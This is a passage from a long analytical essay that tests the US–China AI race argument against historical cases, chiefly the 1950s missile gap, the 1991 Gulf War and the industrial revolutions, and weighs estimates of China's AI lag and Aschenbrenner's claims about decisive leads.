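Counting test and training launchers would raise the Soviet total for 1960 to about 20. Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND Corporation analyst quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said the United States had about 40 ICBMs ready in 1961.

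Until January 1960 the Pentagon's figures showed how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, and part of the error came from critics comparing them with the number the United States planned to build. Analysts had good evidence about Soviet missile tests but almost none about production, and according to the CIA post-mortem, they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave estimates because military planners needed them.

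Analysts also decided that failing to find missile bases did not mean there were none. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only about 14% of the land suitable for ICBMs before the Soviets shot one down in May 1960 and Eisenhower stopped the flights. But even 14% was worth something. If bases are scattered at random, then:

**chance of photographing none of *n* bases = 0.86ⁿ**

A hundred missiles, at five to a base, would need 20 bases, and the planes would have had only about a 5% chance of missing them all. The true chance was higher, since the Soviets could have built bases after a plane had passed. Still, the absence of bases in the photographs should have counted against the largest forecasts. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and made more accurate ICBM forecasts, so the Americans' assumptions were at fault as well as their evidence.

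Air Force intelligence usually gave the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, and the Air Force stood to receive the missiles the United States built in response. The Army often gave lower estimates. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the high estimates by boasting that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the real number mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

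His missile was in fact a poor weapon. The R-7 took about a day to prepare for launch and needed radio stations along its route to guide it. Sometime in 1958, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design. They then rushed the replacement, the R-16, and in October 1960 one exploded on its launch pad, killing scores of people, including the commander of the rocket forces.

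### Corona and the new estimate

Eisenhower had approved a crash programme of his own in February 1958, to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. A Corona satellite dropped its film by parachute in a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air. The first 13 missions returned no pictures. The fourteenth, in August 1960, covered 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, according to *CORONA*, a history by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites. That was more than all the U-2 flights together.

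While campaigning for president in 1960, John F. Kennedy told voters that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that the head of the CIA briefed him that July, so it is wrong to excuse him, as people sometimes do, on the grounds that he had no access to the intelligence. But the official forecast was still 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by the middle of 1961, so he could not have learned from the briefing that the gap was imaginary.

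In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap. Kennedy then said it would be "premature" to judge, which Reeves calls a lie in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. The charge looks too harsh. Six days after Kennedy spoke, Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, drafted a briefing note admitting that his analysts did not know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had.

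Two more Corona missions, in July and August 1961, largely settled the question. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and later reduced it again. According to the CIA's *About CORONA*, the satellites also let American negotiators agree to limits on missiles in the early 1970s, because photographs could show whether the Soviet Union was keeping to them.

### The build-up and Cuba

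By then Kennedy had tripled the rate at which the United States was building missile submarines and doubled its capacity to make Minuteman ICBMs. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) notes that he kept to this plan after the gap disappeared. McNamara called it a hedge, since the Soviet Union could still build a large force. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. The hedge had some basis, since the Soviet Union went from about 50 R-16s in 1962 to 202 by 1965, though the American build-up may have been one reason it wanted them.

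In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. The Soviet defence minister accused the Americans of preparing a surprise attack. Khrushchev could no longer bluff, and he could not afford a crash programme to build ICBMs, but he had plenty of shorter-range missiles. In 1962 he secretly sent some to Cuba, within range of the United States. In the crisis that followed, the two countries probably came closer to nuclear war than at any other time.

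Kahan and Long think Khrushchev's main motive was to repair the strategic balance quickly and cheaply. Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, puts more weight on the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Kennedy secretly agreed to remove as part of the settlement. The same alarm had led Eisenhower to decide in November 1957 to station such missiles in Europe.

Khrushchev also wanted to stop the United States from invading Cuba. He said the missiles would serve both purposes, creating "a balance of fear" that kept the island safe, according to Literary Hub's *What We Still Don’t Know About the Cuban Missile Crisis*. The Cold War International History Project (2024) blames adventurism on both sides, including American plots to assassinate Fidel Castro. Belief in the missile gap therefore contributed to the crisis, but it is unclear how much. In the mid-1950s, the United States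 already had more than 1,200 bombers that could reach Soviet targets, so Khrushchev would have been well behind even if nobody had believed in the gap.

The Gaither panel also gave some good advice. Better radar and bombers that could take off within minutes made a surprise attack less tempting, whether the Soviet Union had four missiles or 400. The case for 600 ICBMs depended much more on the forecast.

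### When the Soviet Union was further along

American analysts had made the opposite mistake a few years earlier. Schultz and colleagues find that between 1947 and 1953 these analysts tended to underestimate the Soviet Union because they thought its technology was far inferior. The first Soviet atomic test and the Soviet hydrogen bomb both surprised them.

In October 1949 a committee of American scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly in the hope of setting an example. A Soviet team that included the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been working on its own hydrogen bomb since 1948. Sakharov wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and would have gone ahead in either case.

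The team tested its bomb on 12 August 1953, nine months after the first American test. The Soviet bomb yielded about 400 kilotons, a small fraction of the American yield, but an aircraft could carry it. The American device was the size of a small building. The United States was clearly ahead in explosive power, but it was much less clear which country led in usable weapons.

Biological weapons are a harder case for opponents of racing. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. It then greatly expanded its own programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas recount this history in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer, and the programme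 came to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the plant, but they did not grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

American restraint did not produce Soviet restraint here. But some Soviet officials also misperceived the race, justifying their work by assuming that the Americans were cheating too. It is also unclear whether the United States lost anything by stopping. Nixon's advisers had argued that a country with nuclear weapons did not need biological weapons to deter an attack. Afterwards, the Americans lacked intelligence and medical defences, which a second weapons programme would not have supplied. A rival's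 secret lead is a reason to respond, but the best response may not be to build the same thing.

### Has anyone counted?

Nobody appears to have systematically counted how often governments imagine races. This would require listing every occasion on which officials feared a rival's new weapon, including the unremarkable ones, and checking each against the rival's archives. Political scientists have compiled datasets of arms races, but they usually identify a race by rising military spending, which doesn't show much about whether either side judged the other correctly.

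The closest thing to a count is a 1974 comparison by Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND during the missile gap, and it covers only one country's forecasts about one rival. He compared the forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that American defence secretaries had made from 1962 onwards with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Even the top of the forecast range was usually too low. Wohlstetter was arguing against people who said that the Pentagon always exaggerated, so he was not neutral, but his comparison does show that it sometimes didn't. The forecasts may also have been low because analysts overcorrected after the embarrassment of 1961.

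American estimates therefore erred in both directions. Americans overestimated the German bomb program, the first Soviet ICBM force, and the Soviet bomber fleet of the mid-1950s, which the Air Force expected to reach 700 or 800 but which never exceeded about 150. They underestimated Soviet progress on the first atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb, the missiles of the later 1960s and biological weapons. Because these are famous cases and not a fair sample, they can't show how often estimates were too high or too low. False alarms may be over-represented, because errors as large as forecasting 500 missiles when there were four are memorable.

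### What each side can see of the other's AI

American analysts know far more about Chinese AI than their predecessors knew about Soviet missiles. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts several organisations near the frontier in each country. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A company can still tune a model to do well on familiar tests, but outsiders with access to the model would soon disprove a boast like Khrushchev's.

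China can see less of American models. Outsiders can test a released model by scoring its answers, but developers publish little about how the most capable ones work. Fudan University, summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code or the size of their models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, only four were fully open source.

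Chips are the nearest equivalent to missiles because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Analysts can estimate a country's stock from sales figures and satellite photographs of data centres. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad make the Chinese total uncertain, and even an exact count would not show how many chips were training a new model. James Lewis of CEPA adds that there are so many AI statistics, and so little agreement about which matter, that a careful selection can support any story.

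### How far behind China is

The published estimates measure different things.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023, on an index combining many tests | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026, on the same index | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index | Best Chinese and American models in March 2026, by score | 2.7% |

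Epoch AI, a research group, finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American. The four-month estimate in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) is only a rough guide to how far China is behind, because some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American. Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

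Stanford's researchers go further, saying that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The width of that 2023 range shows how much the measured gap depends on the test.

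A percentage is also hard to translate into time. The 2025 edition of the index took its headline gap from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% is on the same scale, where the top models score about 1,500, it comes to roughly 40 points. By the standard formula for such ratings:

**chance that a voter prefers the leader = 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%**

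Stanford and Epoch could both be right, because the gap could be small in votes on everyday questions and still be several months on hard tasks.

Even a gap in months depends on how analysts define it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model seldom matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, and a Chinese model scores 105 in December. The gap is 11 months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and five months if measured from the July model, which it falls short of. If American scores are assumed to rise steadily between the two releases, they reach 105 in April, which makes the gap eight months. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare the lines.

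All of these estimates put Chinese AI close to American AI, though they predate the American releases of autumn 2026. The missile gap is therefore a poor reason to dismiss Chinese competition. In 1961 the United States feared it was behind when it had ten times as many ICBMs as the Soviet Union. In AI, anyone can test China's products, and they are good. The missile gap is more relevant to claims about things nobody outside China has seen, such as a secret state programme to build superintelligence. Those claims resemble the forecasts of 1957, in which what the Soviet Union could do was treated as what it was doing. The companies and officials who make such claims may also benefit from them, as the Air Force did.

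The remaining uncertainty matters for Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed six-month pause for safety, because the United States would stay ahead if its lead were 14 months but fall behind if it were four.

Unreleased models make the true lead harder still to judge. American companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Chinese companies may too. For any given level of ability:

**gap in building = gap in release + American delay − Chinese delay**

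If released American models are seven months ahead of released Chinese ones, and American companies hold a model back for four months while Chinese companies hold theirs for one, the real gap is ten months. The American delay could grow if companies decide that some models are too dangerous to release. Chinese officials would then have to guess at American progress, much as Americans guessed about Soviet missiles in 1960. Corona satellites could end the guessing about missiles because missile bases are visible from orbit, but unreleased models aren't, so each government has to rely on spies or on what the other side discloses.

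## The 1991 Gulf War and the value of a technological lead

The size of the American lead in AI is a separate question from how much it would be worth in a war. Leopold Aschenbrenner's main evidence about its military value is the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. An American-led coalition assembled an army in Saudi Arabia and began bombing on 17 January 1991. Its ground forces attacked on 24 February, and the fighting stopped 100 hours later with Kuwait free and the Iraqi army fleeing.

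In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner credits this result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He writes that the difference was "utterly and completely decisive", though not "godlike or unfathomable". He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

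This argument claims that a lead of decades wins wars with few losses, and that superintelligence would turn a lead of a few years into one of decades. The Gulf War is evidence only about the first claim, because nobody in 1991 had built a lead of decades in a few years.

### Checking the figures

Aschenbrenner's numbers resemble the ones that circulated during and just after the war, before researchers had better evidence. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study commissioned by the US Air Force, compared aerial photographs with the accounts of Iraqi prisoners. *The Perfect Enemy*, by the political scientist John Mueller (1995), recalculated Iraqi strength and losses. *Victory Misunderstood*, by Stephen Biddle (1996), used the survey to work out why the coalition lost so few people.

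| | Aschenbrenner | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of Iraq's army | Fourth-largest in the world | Sixth at best (Mueller) |
| Iraqi troops facing the coalition | At least about as many as the coalition had | At most 336,000 when the bombing began (survey), perhaps under 200,000 (Mueller), against a coalition peak of 795,000 |
| Iraqi tanks | Over 3,000 destroyed | 2,633 destroyed or abandoned, out of 3,475 (survey) |
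| Iraqi dead | 20,000–50,000 | 19,000–22,000 (survey), a few thousand (Mueller) |
| Iraqis wounded or captured | Hundreds of thousands | About 87,000 captured, number of wounded disputed |
| Coalition dead | 292 | 240 (Biddle) |
| Coalition tanks lost | 31 | At most 36 armoured vehicles lost to enemy fire in the main attacking corps (Biddle) |

The claim that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army has persisted, and a 2021 account from the Mitchell Institute, which promotes air power, repeats it. Mueller took his ranking from a standard yearbook. He adds that, without reservists, Iraq's forces were also smaller than those of Turkey, Iran and Pakistan.

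The error about troop numbers matters more. American intelligence counted Iraqi divisions and assumed that each was at full strength. Prisoners later described smaller divisions, with many men at home on leave when the bombing started. The survey estimates that after further desertions and deaths, 200,000 to 222,000 Iraqis remained when the ground attack began, so the coalition outnumbered them by nearly four to one. Aschenbrenner says an attacker normally needs three or five to one against entrenched defenders, and on these figures the coalition had more than three to one.

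Nobody had Iraqi records of the dead, so researchers had to infer the number. Mueller starts with the prisoners. Of the first 37,000 in American custody, only 800 needed medical attention, and a fifth of those had problems such as dehydration rather than battle wounds. At that rate, about 1,500 of all the prisoners had battle wounds. Modern wars usually produce about three wounded for each person killed, which suggests around 500 dead in the units the prisoners came from. American troops reported burying 577 Iraqis. Iraqi or Saudi soldiers may have buried many more, and some badly wounded men probably died before anyone captured them, but tens of thousands of deaths are hard to reconcile with so few wounded.

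Many of the lost tanks had also never been hit. One team of investigators found 163 tanks on the battlefield after the war, 78 of which had no hits.

Even with these corrections, the coalition's losses were astonishingly low. Biddle calculates that it lost fewer than one person for every 3,000 in its forces, less than a tenth of the Israeli rate in the 1967 Six-Day War and less than a twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France in 1939–40. Every published forecast of coalition losses was too high, the closest by a factor of three.

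### What the bombing did

The ground war took 100 hours, but it followed more than five weeks of bombing, which some historians think had already won the war. Hallion argues in *Storm over Iraq* that stealth and precision weapons shattered Iraq's forces, and Lewis writes in *The Persian Gulf War* that "air power won the Gulf War".

Daryl Press, another political scientist, disagrees. According to Defense Statecraft's blog post *Airpower in the Gulf War* (2007), he argues that the bombing did not seriously damage the Iraqis' mobility, command and communications, supplies or morale, and did not destroy enough of their forces. The post finds his evidence inconclusive.

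The Air Force's own survey partly supports him. Bombing destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the area, 30% of its other armoured vehicles and 59% of its artillery. But the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, lost less than 24% of its tanks. American commanders believed that aircraft had destroyed 388 tanks in three of the Guard's armoured and mechanised divisions, but the CIA later counted 166 from photographs. Most of the bombs dropped on Iraqi troops in and around Kuwait were unguided and did little damage to dug-in tanks. Guided weapons did much better. Of 239 laser-guided bomb impacts that analysts could examine around the Guard's positions, 106 had destroyed or badly damaged a vehicle.

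Press's argument is weaker on morale. Tens of thousands of conscripts near the border surrendered almost without a fight, many of them hungry and worn down by weeks of air attack. Mueller replies that they had never wanted to fight and that most desertions came before the war. The air attacks and the conscripts' reluctance to fight probably both contributed. Air power also pinned the Iraqi army in place. When Iraqi troops attacked the Saudi town of Khafji in late January, aircraft spent eight hours bombing the divisions waiting to support the attack, until those divisions retreated. The Iraqis also had no reconnaissance flights, so they did not see the coalition move two corps far to the west for a flanking attack.

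Still, about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of them fought back. That is more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944, which was fewer than 500. The bombing therefore cannot explain why the ground troops who met those tanks lost so few people.

### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's own explanation depends on how those ground battles went. In the best documented one, three troops (company-sized units) of the American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm on the afternoon of 26 February. The battle is called 73 Easting, after a line on the map, because it took place in empty desert.

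Captain H. R. McMaster's troop of nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles attacked at once. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley and one crew member to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had more vehicles than their attackers, and they fought back, firing as the Americans drove past and counterattacking after dark.

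But the Iraqis made basic mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The mounds were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. The Iraqis had laid almost no mines. Their forward observers gave no warning, so many crews were probably out of their tanks when the shooting began, and some took the first explosions for another air raid and ran to the shelters. The Americans hit with 85% of their shots.

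Biddle thinks neither coalition technology nor Iraqi mistakes can explain the result alone. If technology were enough, the US Marines should have suffered heavy losses, because most of their tanks were M60s from the 1960s, without thermal sights or the newest armour. Yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the US Army's training centre in California, an expert "enemy" force with simulated T-72s also almost always beats visiting units with M1s. Poor Iraqi skills can't be the whole explanation either, because skilled armies lost people at much higher rates when they fought unskilled ones in earlier wars. When Britain attacked Italian forces in North Africa in 1941 and Argentine conscripts in 1982, its loss rate was at least ten times the coalition's.

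He concludes that new weapons made old mistakes far more dangerous. For example, a visible sand mound that would be a minor problem against an enemy who can see 500 metres is fatal against one who can hit it from 3,000 metres.

### Refighting the battle on a computer

Researchers from the US Army, DARPA and the Institute for Defense Analyses had reconstructed 73 Easting almost minute by minute, from interviews and surveys of the ground. Biddle ran simulations based on their data, changing one or two things at a time.

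| Simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 2 |
| Americans arrive strung out, like a poorly trained unit | More than 25 |
| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly | About 2 |
| Iraqis get a warning but don't dig in properly, and Americans have no thermal sights | 39 |
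| Iraqis dig in properly and get a warning | Almost 50 |

Taking away the thermal sights increases losses by 14 vehicles when the Iraqis make both mistakes (16 − 2), but by 37 when they have a warning (39 − 2). Biddle calls this an interaction between skill and technology, because the two increases would be about the same if the effects simply added up.

In the last case, the Americans keep all their technology and still lose more than 70% of their vehicles. Properly dug-in tanks stay below ground level until their crews see a target, so thermal sights can't detect them at long range and the two sides fight at close range. This result counts against the expectation that a technological lead guarantees an easy victory.

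However, the simulation assumes that Iraqi crews are as good as American ones, apart from the mistakes Biddle adds. The last case therefore describes an excellent army with older weapons, rather than the actual Iraqi army with better-dug positions. When the Iraqis correct only one mistake, the Americans still win with very few losses. This supports Aschenbrenner's argument more than Biddle's conclusions might suggest, since few armies avoid every serious mistake. China's army has not fought a major war since 1979, and nobody knows how well it would fight.

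### Press's reply

Press thinks Biddle has made the war more complicated than it was. According to Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Press holds that the coalition's superior skill and superior technology were each enough to win. For skill, he cites the Burqan oil field, where Marines with older equipment repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. For technology, he cites the Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fought at very short range and still lost badly to M1s.

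Biddle replies that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which usually brings far fewer losses than attacking prepared positions. At the Wadi al Batin, he says, the Iraqis had closed the distance but were still poor soldiers. At least 76 T-72s scored four to eleven hits between them, but still knocked out four M1s.

Both answers are good, but Biddle and Press are partly explaining different things. Biddle asks why coalition losses were lower than in any comparable war, while Press asks why the war was so one-sided. Press's question is closer to Aschenbrenner's claim, which is about decisive victory. Technology looks less distinctive as an explanation for that kind of victory, because Israel won decisively in 1967 without a lead of decades. If Press is right, a large technological lead may be sufficient for victory without being necessary.

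Others in the dispute give technology more credit. Thomas Keaney, who worked on the Air Force survey, stresses the aircraft, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts point to the coalition's better knowledge of where both sides' forces were. Mueller gives technology the least credit. He thinks the war mainly showed how easy it is to run over an army that lacks effective leadership, plans or morale. Iraq left its western flank open even after Newsweek had printed a map that closely matched the American plan. Iraqi commanders may have assumed that an army would get lost in the desert there. The coalition found its way with satellite navigation receivers, which truckers and boat owners could already buy cheaply. Iraq never bought any, so at least part of the coalition's lead came from Iraq's failure to adopt a commercially available technology.

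Biddle's account fits the evidence best, though it rests heavily on one battle. He warned against paying for faster modernisation by cutting training, because a less skilled army endangers its own country more than less advanced weapons do. By the same reasoning, the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new AI models would do more harm than good if units had no time to learn to use them.

Aschenbrenner could reply that, unlike in 1991, skill could come with the technology. If AI systems planned the operations and drove the tanks, a country that led in technology would also lead in skill. An AI lead could then be more valuable than the coalition's lead was. But the Gulf War would lose its main value as a precedent, since the coalition's skill belonged to people who had trained for years.

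### The revolution in military affairs

In the 1990s most American planners took a simpler lesson from the war, drawing on an idea that predated it. According to CSET, Soviet theorists in the 1980s feared that American sensors and precision weapons would cancel out the advantage of their larger armies in Europe. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, adapted their thinking into what became the "revolution in military affairs", a combination of new ways of fighting and new organisation, often with new technology, that makes existing methods obsolete. He insisted that technology makes such a revolution possible but can't bring it about by itself.

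After the Gulf War, many people dropped that qualification, treating precision weapons as the revolution itself and expecting technology to remove the confusion of battle. American generals presented the war as revealing the future of warfare, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes that a major Pentagon review cited laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft from the war to support its advice on what to buy.

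Later wars seemed to confirm the lesson. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how Americans credited air power with success in Bosnia and Kosovo, although large local armies were also fighting on the ground. By the end of the decade, the belief had spread well beyond the armed forces. The National Interest's *America’s Success in the Gulf War Forever Changed the World* describes the hope that international institutions, backed by this new American power, could finally solve real security problems.

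The end of the war in 1991 was already a warning. RealClearHistory's *Gulf War 'Success' Bred American Hubris* (2022) argues that the United States handled it haphazardly. Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq to remove Saddam Hussein and took Baghdad in about three weeks. Advanced forces had again defeated a weaker army. But insurgents with rifles and roadside bombs then fought the occupation for years, and about 4,500 American troops had died by the time the United States withdrew in 2011. The United States still had its technological lead, but the lead was much less useful for governing a country than for defeating its army. A plan to dominate a rival through superintelligence would face the same problem after the victory, unless AI could also govern.

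Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides have used satellites, guided missiles and enormous numbers of drones, yet the front has often resembled the Western Front of 1916. Ukraine's 2023 offensive, which used Western tanks, stalled in deep Russian minefields under artillery and drone attack, much as Biddle's simulations would suggest. Tuck reports that Ukrainian soldiers were using an old Maxim machine gun every week because it worked well against massed attacks. He warns that armed forces keep returning to the belief that better information technology will bring quick and easy victory.

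The war between Russia and Ukraine shows how quickly some technological leads vanish. Both armies have changed their drones within weeks or months, and each has copied the other's successes. Neither had a lead of 20 or 30 years, however, so the war does not show that such a lead would be useless.

### Two decades of preparation

Aschenbrenner does not explain how he arrived at a lead of 20 to 30 years. The figure is clearly too high for tanks. The M60s that many Marines drove were an older design than Iraq's T-72s, and even the M1 was only about a decade newer. The coalition was much further ahead in stealth, guided bombs and satellite navigation.

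The United States had built this lead slowly. Hallion calls the victory the product of two decades of change in American defence policy, doctrine and operations. American aircraft had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. Work on the satellite navigation system began in 1973, and the stealth aircraft that bombed Baghdad first flew in 1981. At about the same time, the Army opened its training centre in California, where units learned by losing to an expert mock enemy. The coalition then had more than five months to assemble in Saudi Arabia, because Iraq did not attack while the coalition was weak.

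Most of the advantage came from steady spending and repeated testing, although the effort also involved some secret crash work. CSET, writing about AI, lists dependable testing methods among the signs that a real military revolution is approaching.

### Compressing decades into years

Aschenbrenner would say that this history is exactly what superintelligence will change. His claim can be put as a simple formula:

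**value of the lead, in years of ordinary progress = lead in calendar years × speed-up**

He forecasts a century of military progress in about a decade, which is a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which matches his description of the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal only ten years, and a seven-month lead, Epoch AI's average for the gap between American and Chinese models, would equal about six.

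The speed-up has to apply to factories, testing and training as well as research. By Amdahl's law, if half the work of getting a weapon into use stays at its old pace, the whole process can at most double in speed, even if research becomes instant. A three-year lead would then be worth six years at most. For a tenfold speed-up, no more than a tenth of the work can stay at its old pace.

Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or "the many frictions that could slow things down". He also expects robots to speed up the factories, and suggests that superhuman hacking might shut down an enemy's forces without new weapons, which would avoid most of the delay. Either claim could be true, but the Gulf War is not evidence for either.

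Current weapons programmes could provide useful evidence. Analysts could measure how long a weapon takes to get from design to regular use when AI does much of the research, and which stages become shorter. They could also check whether simulated tests predict real ones well enough to replace them. Ukraine's drones suggest that small, cheap weapons can already change very fast, but also that a rival can copy them almost as fast. Missile defences and submarines take far longer to build, and Aschenbrenner's strongest claims, about disarming a nuclear power, depend on beating such weapons.

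## The industrial revolutions and who gained from them

A technological lead can also strengthen a country's economy, which pays for its armies in the long run. The favourite precedent is Britain, which pioneered steam engines and cotton mills and was the leading economic power for most of the nineteenth century. The argument is that the country that leads in AI will lead the twenty-first century. The precedent supports the premise that the first country to arrive gains a decisive advantage, though one that builds up over decades and without a war.

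### The argument in Washington

In July 2025 the White House published its *AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes Mike Wirth, the head of the oil company Chevron, who said that America "has triumphed in every industrial era". But the Bessemer process for making cheap steel came from England, and the petrol car came from Germany. American companies went on to make far more steel and cars, so the record Wirth cites is a better argument for adopting inventions quickly than for making them first.

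The president's Council of Economic Advisers gave a fuller version in January 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI will bring a second "Great Divergence". The first was the period when industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. The Council cites the historian Kenneth Pomeranz, whose book *The Great Divergence* (2000) made the term popular. Pomeranz argues that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as Britain until late in the eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead largely because it had coal in convenient places and could get cotton and food from the Americas. Other historians give more credit to British science, high wages or political institutions. It is hard to find a race in any of these accounts, because China's rulers were not trying to industrialise.

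The Council's forecast is also less certain than the slogans. It expects gains for countries that "embrace" AI (quoted in Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution*, 2026), and embracing a technology is different from inventing it. The studies it collects estimate that AI will eventually raise GDP by anywhere from about 1% to more than 45%. It also warns of a long delay, since much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from investments companies made in the 1970s and 1980s.

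### Two explanations of economic leadership

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who has studied China's AI plans, offers the most developed challenge to this argument. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he accepts that industrial revolutions change which country is most powerful, but disagrees about how they do so.

The usual explanation is that a country makes a breakthrough in a leading industry, one that is new and growing fast, and has it almost to itself for a while. The profits make the country rich and powerful, and by the time others catch up it is already ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, who wrote that great powers had historically risen through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's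 Electricity* that the same reasoning led American officials in the 1980s to fear Japan, which was strong in consumer electronics and semiconductors.

Ding's rival explanation starts with general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and make other inventions more valuable. Such a technology does little at first, because companies have to invent equipment to go with it, train people and reorganise their work, which takes decades. Rival countries can usually get the technology during this time, so having it first matters less. The country that spreads it most widely then has faster productivity growth in many industries at once, and eventually a larger and more efficient economy than its rivals.

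The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories got their big productivity gains from electricity only in the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in 1990. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged, still driving the machines through shafts and belts. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory to suit the work.

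| | Leading industries | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the advantage | Inventing and dominating a few new industries | Spreading a technology across the economy |
| When the gains come | Early, before others catch up | Decades after the invention |
| People who matter most | Top scientists and inventors | A broad base of ordinary engineers |
| Advice to governments | Fund breakthroughs and stop leaks | Train people and help businesses adopt |

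### Britain, America, Germany and Japan

Ding attributes Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution to the spread of machinery through many trades rather than to dominance in cotton or steam. His evidence includes the country's large supply of practical engineers. Some learned at mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, and associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. The timing also supports his argument, since the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after James Watt's steam engine.

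Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. Britain stayed ahead for decades after that, which suggests that its lead depended on more than secrecy.

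Historians disagree about how widely machinery improved British industry, and Ding's account depends on the answer. Crafts and Knick Harley found that productivity growth before 1830 came mostly from a few industries such as cotton, which fits the older explanation. Peter Temin objected that Britain also exported many other manufactured goods, which would have been unlikely if most of its industries had not improved.

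The second revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, supports Ding's argument better. Germany led in chemistry, and its companies made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes by the eve of the First World War, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. Dominating a new industry is therefore not enough to take the economic lead. Ding credits the American success to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread from gun-making to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American companies also applied basic chemical processes across many industries. However, the United States had other advantages, including abundant natural resources and a single market of almost 100 million people by 1914, so the comparison with Germany doesn't establish how much of its success came from diffusion.

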